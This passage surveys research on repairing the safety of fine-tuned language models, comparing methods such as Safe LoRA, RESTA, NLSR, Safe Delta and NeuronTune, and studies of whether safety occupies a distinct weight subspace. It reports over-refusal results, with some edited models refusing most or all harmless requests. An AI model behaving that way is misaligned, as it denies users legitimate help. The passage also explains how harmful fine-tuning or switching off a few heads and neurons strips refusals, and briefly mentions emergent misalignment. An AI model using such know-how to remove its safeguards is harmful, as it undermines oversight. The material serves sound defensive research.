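A correction prepared in advance can repair one fine-tuned model and damage another. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested RESTA and Safe LoRA on three published models built on Llama-3-8B, one each for programming, mathematics and medicine. The table gives the share of harmful queries that drew a response a judge model rated unsafe. The last row is their own method, EnchTable.

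| Repair | Programming | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 47.1% | 8.3% |
| RESTA | 2.0% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 57.6% | 4.8% |
| EnchTable | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

RESTA worked well on the first two models but nearly tripled the unsafe rate of the third. Safe LoRA made the mathematics model less safe and cut its average score on two mathematics tests from 59.7% to 3.0%. The team ran both methods as comparisons for its own and may not have found their best settings, but a fixed correction is much less appealing if it needs careful tuning for every model.

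Yi, Zheng and colleagues had already criticized fixed safety vectors for this in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (May 2024). They added that dropping random parts of the update helps only if those parts happen to be the harmful ones. From then on, many teams examined the fine-tuned model first and changed only selected parts, but they disagreed about how large those parts should be.

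### Learning a mask over the update

Yi and colleagues called their method SOMF, for subspace-oriented model fusion. It multiplies every entry of the fine-tuning update by its own number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask m, and for a single fine-tuned model the repair is

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + λ (m ⊙ Δθ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and λ sets the overall strength. With λ = 1, the mask (0, 1) turns the two-weight update (−1, 3) into (0, 3), the ideal repair. The second two-weight model, whose update of (1, 3) should have been (1, 2), needs the mask (1, 2/3). A mask of zeros and ones can't produce that, but SOMF also allows fractions.

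The team finds the mask by training. Each entry of the update gets an adjustable score w, and the chance of keeping the entry is e^w / (1 + e^w). A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training needs to know how a small change in w would alter the result, which a hard choice between 0 and 1 hides, so SOMF uses a smooth substitute:

m = σ((w + log(u / (1 − u))) / τ)

Here σ(x) is e^x / (1 + e^x), u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a smaller τ pushes m closer to 0 or 1. The team then trains only the scores, using direct preference optimization on pairs of safer and less safe responses. This method makes the safer response more probable relative to the less safe one.

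This training tests the whole masked model at once, so it can account for entries that matter only in combination. It takes a lot of computation for a post-hoc repair, because it trains one score for every entry in the update. The training pairs also cover safety but not the user's task, so the training doesn't measure how much task performance is lost as the mask approaches all zeros, which would restore the aligned model exactly. Yi and colleagues nevertheless reported safer models with little loss of task performance on instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi, on programming and on mathematics.

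### Repairing some layers and leaving others

Choosing among a few dozen layers is much simpler than choosing among billions of weights. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, took over Safe LoRA's test for suspicious layers and changed what happens to a layer that fails it. They first train a second LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with safe responses. One such adapter serves all later tasks. If a layer's cosine is below the threshold τ, they replace its update with a blend:

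ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

All other layers keep their updates. The team tested four models on mathematics and medical questions. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses on the DirectHarm benchmark. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | Llama-2-7B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
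| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% / 11.3% | 58.4% / 18.2% | 55.2% / 5.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% / 28.3% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 72.6% / 12.5% |
| RESTA | 74.2% / 11.9% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 57.1% / 5.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% / 15.1% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 71.4% / 10.7% |
| SafeInstruct | 77.4% / 12.5% | 72.7% / 13.7% | 71.2% / 12.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% / 8.8% | 72.9% / 8.2% | 72.2% / 8.1% |

The RESTA row is the clearest evidence against correcting the whole model. In all three columns, its scores on both measures are close to those of the model before fine-tuning. At these settings, RESTA restored safety largely by undoing what the model had learned. SafeMERGE removed most of the harm and kept nearly all of the learning.

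It is less certain that SafeMERGE's results come from choosing the right layers. The Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2 models ended up safer than before fine-tuning, so the adapter must have added safety that the original models lacked. Djuhera and colleagues write that the test for suspicious layers catches updates opposed to the safety direction, but the test, like Safe LoRA's, does not depend on the sign of an update.

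But the choice of layers matters. When the team picked layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them instead of by the cosine, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its responses were harmful. The model had scored 73.8% before any extra mathematics training, so a bad selection can also damage the mathematical ability it already had. The threshold, τ, also needs tuning. A higher τ merges more layers, which improves safety but lowers accuracy, and the best values ranged from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1.

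EnchTable corrects every layer, but by an amount that depends on the fine-tuned model. Like RESTA, it starts from a single safety vector. It obtains this vector by training an aligned model on harmful answers while treating the model's output as a linear function of its weights, which should keep unrelated changes out of the vector. Before adding the vector to a fine-tuned model, EnchTable rescales it to a tenth of the length of that model's own update. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the safety vector and of the update in each layer, computes an interference score s from their overlap, and multiplies the layer's share of the vector by e^(−s). A layer with no overlap gets the full correction, a layer with s = 1 gets 37% of it, and a layer with s = 2 gets 14%.

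On the medical model, a version of EnchTable that changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, lowered the unsafe rate to 0.2%. Accuracy was 73.8%, about the same as the 73.7% without repair. RESTA had made the same model less safe, so adapting the vector to each model probably helped a lot, though EnchTable also extracts its vector differently.

### Transplanting neurons from a safer model

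Correcting whole layers can still overwrite weights that the task needs. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to Safe LoRA in *NLSR* and proposed neuron-level safety realignment instead. Like Wei and colleagues, they use "neuron" to mean an individual entry of a weight matrix, here one of the thin matrices of a LoRA adapter.

The method needs a reference model that is safer than the original. The team builds one by extrapolation, from the weights W₀ after instruction tuning and the weights W_aligned after further training on safety preferences:

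W_reference = (1 + β) W_aligned − β W₀

If preference training moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.5, then β = 0.5 moves it half that distance further, to 0.65. The method runs safety examples through the reference model and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of its outputs. It projects the weights onto these directions and marks the largest 20% of the resulting entries as safety-critical. For each layer, it then computes the cosine between the marked entries in the reference model and the same entries in the fine-tuned model. It chooses layers to repair at random, with a higher probability for those that have drifted further from the reference. In those layers, it copies the marked entries from the reference model and leaves the rest unchanged.

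Yi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. After training on news topics, NLSR cut harmful responses from 55.7% to 19.7% and lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.8%. Safe LoRA cut harmful responses to 48.5% and lowered accuracy to 75.7%. On school mathematics, NLSR cut harmful responses from 53.2% to 15.4%, and Safe LoRA cut them to 45.0%. Accuracy was 51.0% without repair, 55.6% with NLSR and 27.2% with Safe LoRA. NLSR's gain of 4.6 points may be partly chance, because the transplanted entries were chosen for safety and are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics.

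These results support finer selection, but NLSR also had safer weights to restore from. Safe LoRA can only remove parts of an update, while NLSR brings in weights from a model built to be safer than the original. Its results depended heavily on that reference model, and picking the right entries is of little use if the model's safety is weak. When the team had aligned the original model with one of four kinds of preference training, NLSR left 17.0% to 31.9% of responses harmful after fine-tuning on film reviews. When they had aligned it only by training it to imitate sample responses, NLSR left 46.6% harmful, down from 53.3%.

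### Removing single changes

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) went down to single parameters with IRR, short for identify, remove and recalibrate. Their paper appeared the next year as *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025). IRR looks at each entry of the update and asks two things about it. The first is its sign: an entry is suspect if it pushes its weight the opposite way from a safety vector. The second is its importance, which the team estimates with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight θᵢ, this is

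Fᵢ = average over the examples of (∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)²

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the wanted response. A large Fᵢ means that even a small change in the weight alters the response a lot. IRR removes entries that are both suspect and important, so those weights return to their values before fine-tuning.

IRR's sign test handles the case that Safe LoRA gets wrong. In the first two-weight model, the update is (−1, 3) and the safety vector is (2, 0). The update's first entry has the wrong sign, and removing it leaves the ideal (0, 3). In the second model, the update is (1, 3) and no sign conflicts with the vector, so IRR removes nothing. IRR uses a safety vector better than Safe LoRA does, but it still depends on whether the vector points at the real damage.

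Removing some entries can disrupt others that had adapted to them, so IRR adjusts the entries it keeps. It does this using the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The team reported that, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, IRR made responses to plain harmful requests and jailbreaks safer while maintaining task performance.

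Antidote, by Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), is a simpler, related method that, in a single step after fine-tuning, prunes the weights it identifies as responsible for harmful content. Pruning sets a weight to zero, which is a more drastic edit than removing its update. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.47, IRR would restore it to 0.50, while pruning would set it to 0 and so also remove the value it had before fine-tuning. However, pruning doesn't depend on how the harmful weights arose, so a company could apply it without knowing the learning rate or the length of a customer's training run. Wei and colleagues had used pruning to remove a model's refusals, while Antidote uses it to reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues report that it lowers harmfulness while maintaining task accuracy.

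### Safe Delta: a safety budget for each update

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variety of data that customers upload to a fine-tuning service. A repair strong enough for a model trained on harmful data may ruin one trained on harmless data, while a gentler repair may leave the first model unsafe. The method therefore sets a limit on the loss of safety and calculates how much of each update it can keep within that limit.

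It has three stages. Safe Delta estimates how much the update has damaged safety, selects the parameter changes that preserve the most utility while keeping the total safety loss under the limit, and then adds a compensation vector to offset the loss that remains. In symbols, with a mask m of zeros and ones, the middle stage is

maximize G(m ⊙ ΔW) subject to D(m ⊙ ΔW) ≤ ε

where G is the estimated gain in utility, D is the estimated loss of safety and ε is the limit. The repaired matrix is W + m ⊙ ΔW + v, where W is the aligned matrix and v is the compensation vector.

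Suppose an update consists of four changes with these invented values, and the limit ε is 3:

| Change | Gain in utility | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

The best choice is to keep A and C, for a gain of 8 and a loss of 2. B's gain would be useful, but its loss alone exceeds the limit. The compensation vector then has to offset the loss of 2 from A and C. If another customer's harmless data produced changes with the same gains but a loss of 0.5 each, the total loss would be only 2 and the method would keep all four.

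Safe Delta solves an important part of the fixed-correction problem by basing how much of an update it removes on the estimated damage. It can discard most of a harmful update and leave a harmless one nearly intact, whereas RESTA adds the same vector at the same strength to badly damaged and undamaged models. Safe Delta also weighs the benefit of each change, unlike a test based only on safety. Lu and colleagues reported that, across four varied datasets and several settings, safety held up consistently and models trained on harmless data kept their gains.

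The weak point is the estimate of how much safety a selection of changes loses. Even a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows 2^16,777,216 possible selections, too many to test, so the practical shortcut is to score each change separately and add up the scores, as in the table above. This assumes that a change reduces safety by the same amount whatever else the model keeps. If A and C each reduce safety by 1 alone but by 6 together, the selection exceeds the limit by 3, even though their separate scores add up to only 2. An estimate can also cover only the kinds of harmful request used to produce it. In both cases, a compensation vector based on the same estimate would be too small.

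### How much of a layer to edit

The most direct evidence against coarse edits comes from models not fine-tuned on a new task. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more resistant to jailbreaks with DINM, an editing method that finds a region linked to unsafe answers and changes its weights. They varied the share of a layer's parameters that DINM could edit. Entropy measures how varied the model's wording is, and a very low value usually means repetitive text.

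| Share of the layer edited | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Entropy of answers to harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2% | 6.08 bits | 64.4% |
| 5% | 42.7% | 4% | 5.52 bits | 62.0% |
| 10% | 82.5% | 42% | 3.76 bits | 59.6% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 86% | 1.78 bits | 60.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.23 bits | 0.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 1.09 bits | 0.0% |

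Editing the whole layer produced a model that refused almost everything. Its MMLU score of zero is below the 25% it could get by guessing, so it had stopped giving usable answers. In the 20% row, MMLU had almost recovered, but the model still refused 86% of harmless requests. Results on harmful requests and MMLU alone would have made this edit look successful.

No row combines strong safety with normal behaviour. Pan and colleagues concluded that layer-wide edits are too coarse, but the experiment doesn't isolate coarseness, because editing 5% of a layer is both a smaller and a more selective change than editing all of it. An experiment that separated the two would keep the size of the edit the same and vary only how the parameters were chosen.

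NeuronTune adjusts individual neurons, meaning the units inside a feed-forward layer. It scores each neuron by how strongly its response to a jailbreak prompt affects the probability of a safe answer, and scores neurons for useful answers in a similar way. It then learns a multiplier for each selected neuron without changing the weights. With NeuronTune, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 91.6% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, compared with 91.0% and 41% with DINM. This is strong evidence for careful selection in one model. The advantage was much smaller on Llama-3.1, which refused 49.7% of harmful requests and scored 60.9% on MMLU with NeuronTune, compared with 42.7% and 62.0% with DINM at its 5% setting, the one used in the main comparison.

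Removing the scoring step cut NeuronTune's refusals of harmful requests on Llama-3.1 to 8.5%, below the unedited model's 10.8%, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the trade-off returned as more safety neurons were selected. With the number of utility neurons fixed at 500, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased refusals of harmful requests from 41.3% to 83.7%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 7% and reduced the entropy of the answers to harmful requests from 5.30 to 3.29 bits. NeuronTune still refused far fewer harmless requests than DINM, which refused 42% at a similar level of safety, but the drop in entropy suggests that NeuronTune's text had become much poorer.

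### When safety and usefulness share the same parts

Selecting individual neurons can be more precise than selecting whole layers, because a layer may contain both safety and utility neurons even if no single neuron serves both purposes. Pan and colleagues found both kinds in every layer of Llama-3.1. Safety neurons were most common around layer 13 and in some later layers, and utility neurons were most common in layer 31. Editing any whole layer would therefore change some of each, which editing selected neurons could often avoid.

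It couldn't always do so, because between 64 and 104 neurons belonged to both sets, depending on how many the team selected. That is a small share of sets with up to 2,000 members, but it is well above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers), so two random sets of 2,000 would share about nine. The count also doesn't measure how important the shared neurons are. Wei and colleagues had found that the parts of Llama-2 that mattered most for refusals also mattered for ordinary text, so even a small overlap could be harmful.

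When the task and safety depend on the same layer, neuron or parameter, finer selection only makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose the task requires one weight to fall by 1, and refusals suffer in proportion to the fall. Keeping the change preserves the task, undoing it preserves safety, and undoing half of it sacrifices half of each. NeuronTune's training pushes a shared neuron's multiplier both up and down, and it usually settles near 1, which leaves the neuron almost unchanged. EnchTable weakens its correction where the safety vector and the update overlap, so it favours the task in those layers. *SafeGene* (2026) keeps safety corrections only in layers that respond strongly to harmful inputs and weakly to harmless ones. All three methods avoid shared parts where they can, so someone still has to decide what to do if the damage is in those parts.

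A repair might also restore safety in a different part of the model from where it was lost. NLSR's transplants and Safe Delta's compensation vector can strengthen refusals without undoing the change that weakened them. The 2024 freezing test suggested that fine-tuning can bypass intact safety weights, and a repair might similarly bypass damaged ones. Such a repair wouldn't depend on finding where safety was lost, but its additions could interfere with the task the model was fine-tuned for.

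Scoring parts one by one raises a separate difficulty, which remains even if no part is shared. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests as long as two weights add up to at least 1. Both start at 1, and fine-tuning lowers each by 0.7. Either change alone leaves a sum of 1.3, so each one looks harmless. Together they leave 0.6, and the refusals are gone. More generally, for small changes the effect on a safety loss L is approximately

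ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

where Δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and H is the Hessian. The terms with i ≠ j describe joint effects of two weights, and a score for each weight alone omits them. One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 141 trillion such pairs. SOMF can pick up joint effects because it trains the mask as a whole, and IRR's recalibration uses some of these terms. IRR's importance score, the Fisher diagonal, uses none.

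How often this matters for lost safety is largely unmeasured. The nearest measurement concerns whole layers and comes from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which studies the safety that models lose when they learn to reason. Its method penalizes movement along a safety-related direction during training, at first only in the layers with the highest scores. This restored safety to its original level in a model with seven billion parameters. In a model with three billion, the penalty reduced movement in the chosen layers almost to zero, but safety didn't recover because the later layers moved as far as they did without any penalty, an effect the study calls displacement compensation. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 fixed this, but in the larger model, extending it beyond the range allowed by the method's own diagnostic made safety worse.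 Only testing the complete models showed whether protecting the highest-scoring layers was enough.

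## 2025: testing whether safety has a subspace of its own

The fixed corrections and the selective repairs both assume that some part of the weights matters for safety and for little else. Their results can't settle whether such a part exists, because a repair can succeed for other reasons or fail because of bad settings. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly, without proposing a repair. Their study, first released in May 2025 and later extended, searched the weights and activations of five open models for a subspace that governs safety alone and found none.

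### Building a candidate subspace

The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each has a public base version and a public aligned version, so the team could start from the same difference that Safe LoRA uses:

Δ_align = W_aligned − W_base

If the columns of U_k are the k strongest directions in the singular value decomposition of Δ_align, the projection onto the subspace they span is

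P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

The team set k as a share of the matrix's size. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a share of 25% means 1,024 directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model, took the update ΔW and built two altered models from it:

W_parallel = W_aligned + P_k ΔW

W_orthogonal = W_aligned + (I − P_k) ΔW

The parallel model keeps only the part of the update inside the alignment subspace, and the orthogonal model keeps only the part outside it. Unlike Safe LoRA's fast formula, this projection never enlarges any part of the update.

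Keeping only a quarter of the directions shrinks an update no matter which ones are kept, so the team needed controls. One control uses k random directions from the same decomposition instead of the k strongest. The other uses a decomposition of a matrix of random numbers.

The **energy-kept ratio** measures how much of an update survives:

E_k = ‖P_k ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

This ratio is the squared length after projection divided by the squared length before. Projecting (3, 4, 12) to (3, 4, 0), as in the earlier example, keeps 25/169 of the energy, or about 15%. Projecting onto a random quarter of the directions keeps 25% on average, so an update that favoured the alignment directions would keep well over 25% when projected onto a quarter made up of those directions.

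### The same directions strengthen good and bad learning

In the first experiment, the team fully fine-tuned each aligned model in two separate rounds, one on useful data (20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA) and one on harmful data (4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails). They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini score responses to the AdvBench requests from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores.

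The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with k, at the same rate for the alignment directions and both controls. This was true for both the useful and the harmful updates, so neither kind of training moved the weights towards the alignment directions in particular.

The effect on behaviour was less consistent. The table shows results from keeping a quarter of the directions, either the strongest alignment directions ("top") or a random selection from the same decomposition.

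| Model | Accuracy, before → after useful training | Accuracy with top / random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after harmful training | Harmfulness with top / random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 21% / 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% / 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 64% / 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.55 |
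| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 74% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 24% / 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

The top quarter of directions accounted for more of the harmful learning than a random quarter in all five models, and for more of the mathematics learning in four. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that any update changes behaviour most along these directions, and that they are not specific to safety.

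The directions are sensitive but not safety-specific. Suppose a change of a given size along direction i alters safety by sᵢ and task performance by uᵢ. A sensitive direction has a large sᵢ, and a safety-specific one also has a uᵢ close to zero. A defence that removes part of an update along direction i gains sᵢ in safety and loses uᵢ in task performance, so it needs safety-specific directions. Ranking directions by how far alignment moved the weights can't identify them, because the ranking doesn't depend on uᵢ. Wei and colleagues found the same problem in 2024, when removing the single most important direction for refusals reduced Llama-2's accuracy to near chance.

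One plausible reason for the overlap is that P_k acts only on a matrix's outputs. It limits what a layer can add to the signal, but the update still determines which inputs trigger that addition. Training on mathematics and training on weapons recipes could therefore both change the same influential outputs, but in response to different prompts.

The team wrote that the top directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally, but their figures for the two largest models don't fully support this. In Llama-2-7B, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For accuracy, the shares were 40% and 30%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top quarter raised harmfulness but not accuracy. These directions may therefore be somewhat more important for harm than for mathematics in larger models, but the accuracy figures are too coarse to be sure.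 Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only seven points, so a single point is 14% of the gain.

### Removing the subspace from a mixed update

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive mostly harmless data than purely harmful data. In the second experiment, the team trained on a mixture of 20% BeaverTails data and 80% mathematics, then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update. If the harmful part of the update lay in those directions, removing them should have reduced harmfulness much faster than accuracy.

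As the team removed more directions, the models' harmfulness and their accuracy on the new task both fell. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The projection made models safer roughly in proportion to how much it removed of what they had learned from the new task.

The team also checked the two smaller Qwen models for breakdown and over-refusal. MMLU accuracy stayed at 61–62% in one and 64–65% in the other, and the models refused only 3–6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Restricting the projection to a single layer did not help either. The team tested ten layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found none where the projection separated safety from mathematics.

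Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection to comparing a chat model with its base also applies here, because the top directions of the difference between the two may have little to do with refusals. In the extended study, Ponkshe and colleagues also built the subspace from two Llama models that they had safety-tuned themselves, and got the same pattern. But the tuning was weak. The safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 3.54, much closer to the base model's 4.27 than to the 1.74 of Meta's chat version. It had barely learned to refuse, so its subspace is a poor place to look for refusal. A test with a Llama-3.2-1B model trained by direct preference optimization also agreed with the main results. To answer the objection convincingly, the researchers would need a model that is trained only for safety and is actually safe.

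### Comparing whole updates and activations

The alignment difference might simply be the wrong place to look. The third experiment therefore compared the main directions of different updates with each other. For each update, the team took the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of its energy. With these as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and k₁ and k₂ as their numbers, the **mode subspace overlap** is

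overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be large. For example, in a model with three weights, the plane of changes to the first two weights and the plane of changes to the last two share one direction out of two. Their overlap is 0.5, which is less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes in three dimensions.

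Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, but reversing the sign of an update doesn't change its subspace. If safety had its own subspace, both updates should therefore lie mainly within it and overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped with the safety update even more than the harmful update did.

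Part of this may come from how the updates were produced. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training recipe, while the alignment update started from the base model and came from much longer training done elsewhere. Updates that share a starting point may resemble each other whatever their content. The measure also covers only dominant directions, so it could miss a small safety-specific component.

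The fourth experiment compared activations instead of weights. The team ran mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, 5,000 of each, through aligned and fine-tuned models and recorded the activations at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets often overlapped no more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. The result was the same for activations from earlier tokens and in a test with harmless prompts written to look like ones a model should refuse.

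This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts give the activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), and harmful prompts give (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Both groups span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first number separates them. A refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found can therefore exist even when the overlap is very high.

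Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering experiments, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, show that a given model has directions along which refusal is easy to control. Those experiments don't show that the directions affect only safety, or that they stay the same after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA and similar defences depend on both of these claims.

### What the experiments leave open

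The study covers only linear subspaces, and no fixed set of directions might capture how safety depends on the weights. For example, a model's refusals could depend on the product of two weights. At (3, 0), a small change to the first weight leaves the product at 0, so only the second weight matters, while at (0, 3) only the first does. Safety has a clear structure in this model, but the sensitive direction turns by 90 degrees between the two points. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) looks for structure in a transformed version of the activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, and reports that safety features are separate there although they are entangled in the original activations.

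A safety subspace can also be built from gradients instead of weight differences. Gradients measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, so they target sensitivity more directly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes this approach and finds that the subspace's main directions are few and largely the same for different kinds of harm. Keeping task training out of the subspace protected safety, but utility gradually fell as the subspace grew, as one would expect if its directions are sensitive and only partly specific to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines a subspace by its Fisher information, the measure that IRR also uses. The amount of overlap between this subspace and a full fine-tuning update can distinguish dangerous fine-tuning tasks from safe ones. A subspace can therefore be useful for predicting damage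 even if it isn't specific enough to remove that damage without reducing utility much.

A correction can also be worth using without a safety-specific subspace. In the team's own experiments, training on the mixed data raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With only 75% of the directions kept, accuracy was 27–28% and harmfulness 2.38, so the model retained at least 70% of the gain and less than half of the added harm. Alignment directions and random directions gave almost the same results, so shrinking the update was enough, much as in the interpolation that Farn and colleagues had proposed. The same step worked poorly in Qwen2.5-7B, which kept only one of the seven points of accuracy it had gained and between 39% and 58% of the added harmfulness. Some methods that apply projections during training also do well on their own tests. *A Guardrail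 for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that one of these, GuardSpace, is both safer and slightly more accurate than an earlier method.

The largest models in the study have seven billion parameters, and some later evidence suggests that safety becomes easier to separate in larger ones.

### Later searches for a safety region

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if a model has a real safety region, a method for finding it should return the same region whichever harmful prompts one uses. They ran four published methods on ten datasets each and computed the intersection over union, which is the number of parts selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. Identical regions would score 1. They then removed the parts that also mattered for harmless prompts and computed the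 score again.

| Method and model | What it selects | Full regions | Without utility parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Single weights, by effect on the loss | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Single weights, by effect on the output | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | Entries of LoRA matrices | 0.39 | 0.08 |

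The SNIP and Wanda scores are the ones Wei and colleagues used in 2024, and NLSR is the neuron transplant described earlier. On a Mistral model, NLSR's regions barely overlapped, with a score of 0.01. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fourth method, which selects whole layers.

They read the scores as evidence that current methods don't find a stable region. That is a serious problem for repairs like NLSR, which use a single dataset to choose what to restore. But a score of 1 is a demanding standard. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, so even a score of 0.17 means that some weights are selected far more consistently than chance would explain. Some of that agreement comes from the SNIP score itself, which multiplies by the weight and so favours large weights on any dataset. The drop in scores after removing the utility parts is consistent with this,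 and with the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues described. The remaining agreement could come from a small group of weights that matter across datasets, alongside others that vary with the data.

The best case for such a core comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its second author, Boyi Wei, led the 2024 pruning study. This time the team looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers, rather than weights that help it refuse. They computed the 2024 score on harmful answers, but kept the sign of Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ instead of taking its absolute value. A negative score means setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less probable. They pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

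Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The effect held under several jailbreaks, including one that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. Pruning weights found with requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while pruning random weights of similar size had no such effect. The same procedure couldn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it doesn't find a compact region for everything.

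This contradicts the broadest reading of Ponkshe and colleagues' result, because changes to a fixed set of weights form a subspace, and changes in this one affect harmful answers much more than general ability. It is consistent with their experiments, which examined the dominant directions of weight differences. A scattered set of 80,000 weights would not necessarily appear there. The two teams also studied different behaviours, and Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for producing harm were largely separate from those for refusing it.

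The separation had limits. The pruned models followed instructions less well and more often refused harmless requests and ordinary questions about money. The separation was clear mainly in aligned models and grew stronger with scale, up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In published checkpoints from each stage of OLMo-3-7B's training, a separation beyond refusal itself appeared only with preference training. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some looked harmful but contained nothing usable. This limits pruning as a defence against fine-tuning, as the 2024 test did for freezing.

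In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a mask over neurons and attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) to find the parts behind refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the ASR from 0.8% to 96.9%. It also lowered MMLU from 69.7% to 64.2% and GSM8K from 70.5% to 67.6%. These parts are strongly tied to safety, but the 5.5-point loss on MMLU is hard to reconcile with the team's description of them as orthogonal to general utility. When the team used the mask to decide which weights could change during training on helpful responses, the rate of harmless replies to AdvBench fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary LoRA. This result is more encouraging than the 2024 freezing test, although ordinary training also did little damage here.

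Studies of emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly in general, also point to shared parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Three attention heads ranked in the top five in every copy. Restoring the original contributions of each copy's top five heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

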